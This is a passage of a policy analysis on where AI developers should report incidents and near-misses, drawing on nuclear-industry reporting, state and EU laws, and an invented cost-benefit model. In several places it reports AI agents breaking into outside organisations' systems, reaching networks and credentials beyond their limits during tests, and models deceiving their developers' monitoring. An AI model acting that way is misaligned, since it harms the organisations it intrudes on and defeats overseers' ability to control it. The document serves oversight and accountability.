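| California | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | State officials, who may pass it on | Exempt from public-records law; no safe harbour | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
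| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | State offices | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | State officials | In New York, exempt from public-records law | None specified | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Listed harms; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | EU and national authorities | Confidential; no safe harbour | Four-weekly updates, then a root cause analysis | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
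| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incidents and near-misses, reported voluntarily | NIST, NSA and CISA | None binding | The agencies | Probably exempt from FOIA requests | Root cause analysis recommended | None |

The entry on New York's secrecy comes from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The NRC is the only body in the table that routinely publishes reports that name the company.

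All of these channels depend on someone close to the event noticing it and deciding that it matters. The NRC partly addresses this by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but no government has inspectors stationed at an AI laboratory.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

INPO has 22 members, and in its early years most of its members were regional monopolies. The Forum's six members compete for the same customers, so each has more to lose by being candid than a regional monopoly does. With so few companies, it is also hard to disguise where a report came from.

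Nuclear companies also share the cost of a bad accident, through federal liability law and a mutual insurer that charges poorly rated plants more. Frontier developers have no such insurer, and it isn't settled who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over this. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

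AI companies share a reputation. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Nuclear executives also concluded after Three Mile Island that their companies shared a reputation.

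Frontier developers have no operating licences, so no regulator backs an industry body as the NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom. Developers also keep their most important equipment secret, which makes it harder to arrange visits by rival engineers.

For routing reports, the most important difference between nuclear power and AI is who gets hurt. The plants that needed to hear about Davis-Besse or Byron were all potential INPO members, but AI agents have broken into the systems of organisations that belong to no AI industry body. A confidential exchange among developers does not help those organisations. According to Fischer and Presta, for example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

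Government should therefore get a larger share of AI reports than it would under a copy of the nuclear system. However, secrecy is a reason to limit what those reports contain, since the most useful technical details are often the ones a developer most wants to keep from rivals and attackers.

### Should near-miss reports be voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum's best argument for voluntary near-miss reports is that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling a rival's engineers about an odd test result could itself create a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, and it points out that making companies report doesn't give an agency the staff to respond. It keeps its own exchange separate from mandatory reporting, and said in slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory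 incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum).

The nuclear record partly supports the warning about sharing. A plant's duty to report a fault to the NRC comes from the fault itself, whether or not the plant tells INPO. An AI law could work the same way, and could add that sharing an event with other developers is not evidence that the event was reportable. It should also say that a confidential message to rivals does not replace a required report.

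The objection to short deadlines also has a known answer, which is to require a brief notice first and the explanation later. The NRC requires a telephone call within hours and allows 60 days for the explanation. The American state laws require so little in the first report that 72 hours should be enough.

INPO's private exchange has worked for decades alongside a legal duty to report many near-misses, so the nuclear record gives little support to the idea that near-misses belong mainly in voluntary channels. An AI exchange might be more fragile without the backing of an insurer and a regulator.

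### Should they be mandatory?

In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Zaheed Kara recommends expanding mandatory reporting to include near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and follow-up to make sure companies fix what failed. Kara notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public learned about the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked and the developers' own announcements.

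The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse is a strong argument for independent investigation. The owner misled the NRC, so a longer list of reportable events would not have helped.

Mandatory near-miss reporting can produce too many reports. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near-misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had the same ratio, 40 harmful incidents in a year would come with as many as 12,000 near-misses, far more than a small state office could read carefully. The NRC had this problem before 1979, and it later cut reports from which it learned nothing.

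A general duty to report near-misses would probably fail, but a duty limited to a short list of them could work. The list should use observable triggers, such as altered logs, access to a blocked network or use of a credential nobody gave the agent. Developers would not have to report a bad command that a permission check blocked, unless this kept happening. A short list would miss some useful reports, but AI developers mostly lack the written limits that make the NRC's broader duty workable.

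It also matters which part of government gets these reports. Wei and Heim found that agencies without regulatory powers tend to earn more trust from the people reporting, and that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. They also found agreement in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-miss, since it did no harm. An office that doesn't impose fines would be the better recipient of near-miss reports, provided it can pass on evidence of serious danger.

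### Wider triggers and lighter reports

Arnold and Llerena would accept very short reports to get many more of them. They suggest that a company should report information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or shows that safety or security measures failed. A company busy containing an event could send a simple notice and explain later, or when officials ask. Agencies would have the power to adjust these reporting criteria by regulation and to investigate.

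This is similar to nuclear practice, where the telephone call to the NRC is a light report and a plant must, during an event, tell the NRC about any plant behaviour its staff don't understand. But "unexpected" is a risky trigger to use alone, because staff who see agents misbehave every week stop finding it unexpected. It would be safer to use observable triggers as the minimum, with surprise as an additional reason to report.

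The weakest part of the proposal is its suggestion that companies could anonymise and combine their reports. A combined count would have shown that valves had stuck nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, but it would have left out the useful detail from one event, that operators at Davis-Besse had shut off the cooling water. Combined figures are better suited to a public summary than to the reports analysts work from.

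Arnold and Llerena also note that the voluntary system unfairly exposes companies that volunteer information to more scrutiny than those that say nothing. That is a good argument for mandatory reporting, which would apply equally to both.

### Two tiers

A common compromise is to require reports of grave events and leave the rest voluntary. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) was an early argument for a mixed system. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, described one version to Bloomberg Government. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but could choose whether to report near-misses and operational failures.

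A two-tier system is easy to explain and keeps the number of compulsory reports low. Evidence from data breaches suggests that the mandatory tier can change behaviour. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A company that wants to avoid reporting will interpret an exemption broadly, which is a reason to worry about the five conditions in SB 53's deception rule.

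The problem with this division is that reporting would have been voluntary for both the 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. INPO made voluntary sharing work only by adding deadlines and inspections, and by embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences to argue for a legally mandated system, but the system would cover AI only after deployment. This leaves a gap, because much of the worst behaviour in 2026 occurred in internal tests.

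Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report incidents and near-misses to government, other developers and independent experts. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to government. Developers would receive safety information only if they contributed it, which gives them a reason to join. That rule is sensible for routine lessons but bad for urgent warnings, because a developer that contributes nothing can still have the same dangerous flaw.

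The best-supported arrangement combines elements of all of these. Reporting is mandatory for one tier of events, which includes a short list of near-misses, and the first report requires little detail. Companies can share everything else through a voluntary exchange.

### When a company will report

A simple condition helps to compare these proposals. A company that cares only about its own costs will report an event if

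*B* + *pF* > *C* + *qL*

*B* is the benefit the company gets from reporting, such as help with a fix. *F* is the penalty for staying silent, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. *C* is the cost of preparing and filing the report. *L* is what the company would lose if someone used the report against it, and *q* is how much the report raises the chance of that happening.

In this invented example, reporting a near-miss is worth $50,000 to a company, and the report costs $20,000 to prepare. A lawsuit or lost contract would cost the company $10 million, and a report without confidentiality raises the chance of that by 2 percentage points, for an expected cost of $200,000. Confidentiality cuts the added chance to 0.2 points and the expected cost to $20,000. Where the law requires a report, the fine for not reporting is $1 million and the company has a 10 percent chance of paying it, for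 an expected penalty of $100,000.

| Invented example | Benefit plus expected penalty | Filing cost plus expected cost of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no confidentiality | $50,000 | $220,000 | Silence |
| No duty, confidentiality | $50,000 | $40,000 | Report |
| Duty, no confidentiality | $150,000 | $220,000 | Silence |
| Duty and confidentiality | $150,000 | $40,000 | Report |

In this example, confidentiality affects the company's decision more than the fine does. Without confidentiality, the company would report only if the chance of paying the fine exceeded 17 percent. But with confidentiality alone, reporting is better for the company than silence by only $10,000, and a slightly more nervous company would stay silent. The duty to report raises that margin to $110,000.

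The result changes for a serious event. Suppose an agent has broken into another company's systems, and reporting it would add a 5 percent chance of a $200 million loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million can't outweigh that, even if the developer is certain to pay it. The EU could fine a developer with turnover of $20 billion roughly $600 million, and a 5 percent chance of paying that has an expected cost of $30 million, enough to outweigh the loss from reporting. Courts and regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real difference is probably smaller.

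Each proposal changes a different part of the condition. Light reports lower *C*, sharing information only with contributors raises *B*, and safe harbours lower *q*. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers make an upfront payment and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith, which makes staying silent more expensive.

The condition assumes that someone in charge knows about the event and weighs the options, but Dunn's memo got lost. It also counts only the company's own benefit. Most of the value of a warning goes to other developers and potential victims, which is the basic reason for having a legal duty.

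### Safe harbours for companies

Confidentiality keeps a report from the public. A safe harbour is a stronger protection, a legal promise not to use the report against whoever filed it, within stated limits. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours in pilot schemes, which seems appropriate because little is known about how they affect AI companies.

In a pilot programme modelled on the FAA's, an agency could agree not to base a penalty on a company's own report if the company filed promptly, preserved its logs, warned any outsiders affected and fixed the cause. The agreement would not cover deliberate concealment, recklessness or claims by victims, who should be able to sue using other evidence. Otherwise a company could protect itself from lawsuits by people its agent had harmed just by filing quickly.

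Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reports could invite litigation. Jeanmarie replied that taking part in a reporting system reduces that risk because it gives a company documents showing that it acted reasonably. Whether the documents show this depends on how the company behaved. A report on OpenAI's June security alert would have recorded that staff found the cause and let the test continue, which a plaintiff could have used against the company.

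Federal policy on AI incident reporting changed quickly in late 2026. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the White House task force's October warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A month later, the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells software and bases its account on an unnamed official, so the account needs better confirmation. If it is accurate, the advice would still not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and companies would have to consider what happens to their reports after the 12 months end.

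### Where six kinds of event should go

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 and those that New York and Illinois will add in January. All six events could also be reported voluntarily to federal agencies.

| Event | Present duties | Best-supported destination |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on several companies' models | None, unless serious harm follows | Industry body; government too if it unlocks help with weapons or attackers are using it |
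| An agent breaks its limits inside a test and reaches nobody outside | States: none, unless it meets the deception rule. EU: probably no separate report | Both: a short notice to government, technical details to the industry body |
| An agent breaks into an outside organisation | States: usually none without injury. EU: probably a report within 5 days under the Code, though the Act's coverage is disputed | The victim first, then government, then the industry body |
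| Someone steals model weights and nobody is injured | States: none. EU: probably a report within 5 days | Both, immediately |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring in internal use | States: a report if it meets all five conditions. EU: no deadline unless a serious incident results | Both, with the logs preserved for investigators |
| A person dies | States: a report if loss of control or stolen weights caused the death, or if it was part of a catastrophe. EU: a report within 10 days | Government, with an independent investigation; lessons to the industry body |

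A jailbreak is the clearest example of something to report to the industry body. Other developers can test for it the same day, while a state emergency office could do little with it and a public report would help attackers. But developers outside the Forum's six members need the warning just as much.

The nuclear record supports reporting a control breach inside a test to both the industry body and government. The industry body can ask whether other laboratories use the same test software. Government needs to know because developers have misjudged these events, as OpenAI did in May and June. A notice of a few lines would be enough at first, and the government office could ask for more detail if it saw several similar notices.

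An intrusion is different because the victim may still be exposed. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI found its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. As soon as a developer has good reason to think its agent was involved, it should tell someone at the victim organisation who can act. The report to government should follow within 72 hours and state whether the victim knows.

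A developer whose model weights are stolen needs to quickly send different reports to security agencies and to other developers. Security agencies may be able to trace the thief or work out who might misuse the model. Other developers need to know how the thief got in, and that information fits the "threats" category of the Forum's agreement.

Cases where a model deceives its developer's internal monitoring are the hardest to assign to one channel. Rival developers would learn the most from them, since their own models may deceive monitoring in the same way, but a report detailed enough to be useful could reveal how the company trains and monitors its models. The developer could give government the full record in confidence and give the industry body a description of the behaviour and a test for it. It should report to government even if it isn't sure the deception was deliberate, because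 a company whose monitoring has just failed will have trouble judging how often it has failed before.

Deaths should be reported to government, because bereaved families and the public have a claim to an explanation that a confidential exchange can't meet, and a safe harbour would be hard to justify. The state laws cover fewer deaths than many people would expect. If a chatbot gave one person fatal medical advice, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it to California, because it hadn't lost control of the model and the death toll was far below 50. In the EU, the 10-day rule could apply if the model's involvement led to the death.

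### Filing the same event twice

Reporting one event to two bodies takes extra time, and nuclear companies have complained about having to respond twice to the same lesson. Duplicate reports can still be useful. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife in which reports from air traffic staff made up 7 percent of the FAA's database and added information to another 7 percent that someone else had already reported. An AI developer and the victim of an intrusion would likewise see different parts of it.

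Duplicate reports cause more trouble in the statistics. If ten events are each reported to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, adding the four totals gives 40 events instead of ten. A shared event number would fix this with little effort. Developers could also fill in one common form, with extra pages for each authority's requirements. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of spills and railway accidents at a single contact point and forwards them to the right agencies. A similar system could work for AI. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants its exchange to work with emerging incident reporting systems.

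Forwarding has to be automatic, though, or each body may assume the other has dealt with the matter. The NRC skipped public notices because INPO had already warned the plants. A report to the industry body should therefore never count as a report to government, and a government office that receives a report should check whether other developers know about the incident.

The industry body may change. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the White House accord of September 2026, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation gains disciplinary powers, the confidential exchange should stay separate from the staff who use those powers.

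### Staff who fear speaking

A company can hide an event only if the people who saw it stay quiet, so employees greatly affect how risky it is for the company to stay silent. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) sets out what each side has said in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

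OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that violated its rules on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. The company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said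 the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to reduce outside evaluators' access.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish without exposing private information. The effect on other staff is similar either way. They saw people who had worked on an incident investigation leave abruptly, without a public explanation they could check, and some will reasonably decide to say less to outsiders.

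California's whistleblower rules might not help an employee in Korbak's position, because they don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when speaking to it is part of the employee's job. Legislators could extend the rules to cover reports to approved outside evaluators and the industry body's analysts. Companies could also state in writing, before an investigation starts, what their staff may tell the investigators.

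ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal AI law, would protect whistleblowers by statute and let either their disclosures or a company's incident report prompt a government examination. Employees would still have to come forward, however. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people don't report, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. A neutral agency like NASA would have to keep its promises for years before employees at a handful of laboratories trusted it.
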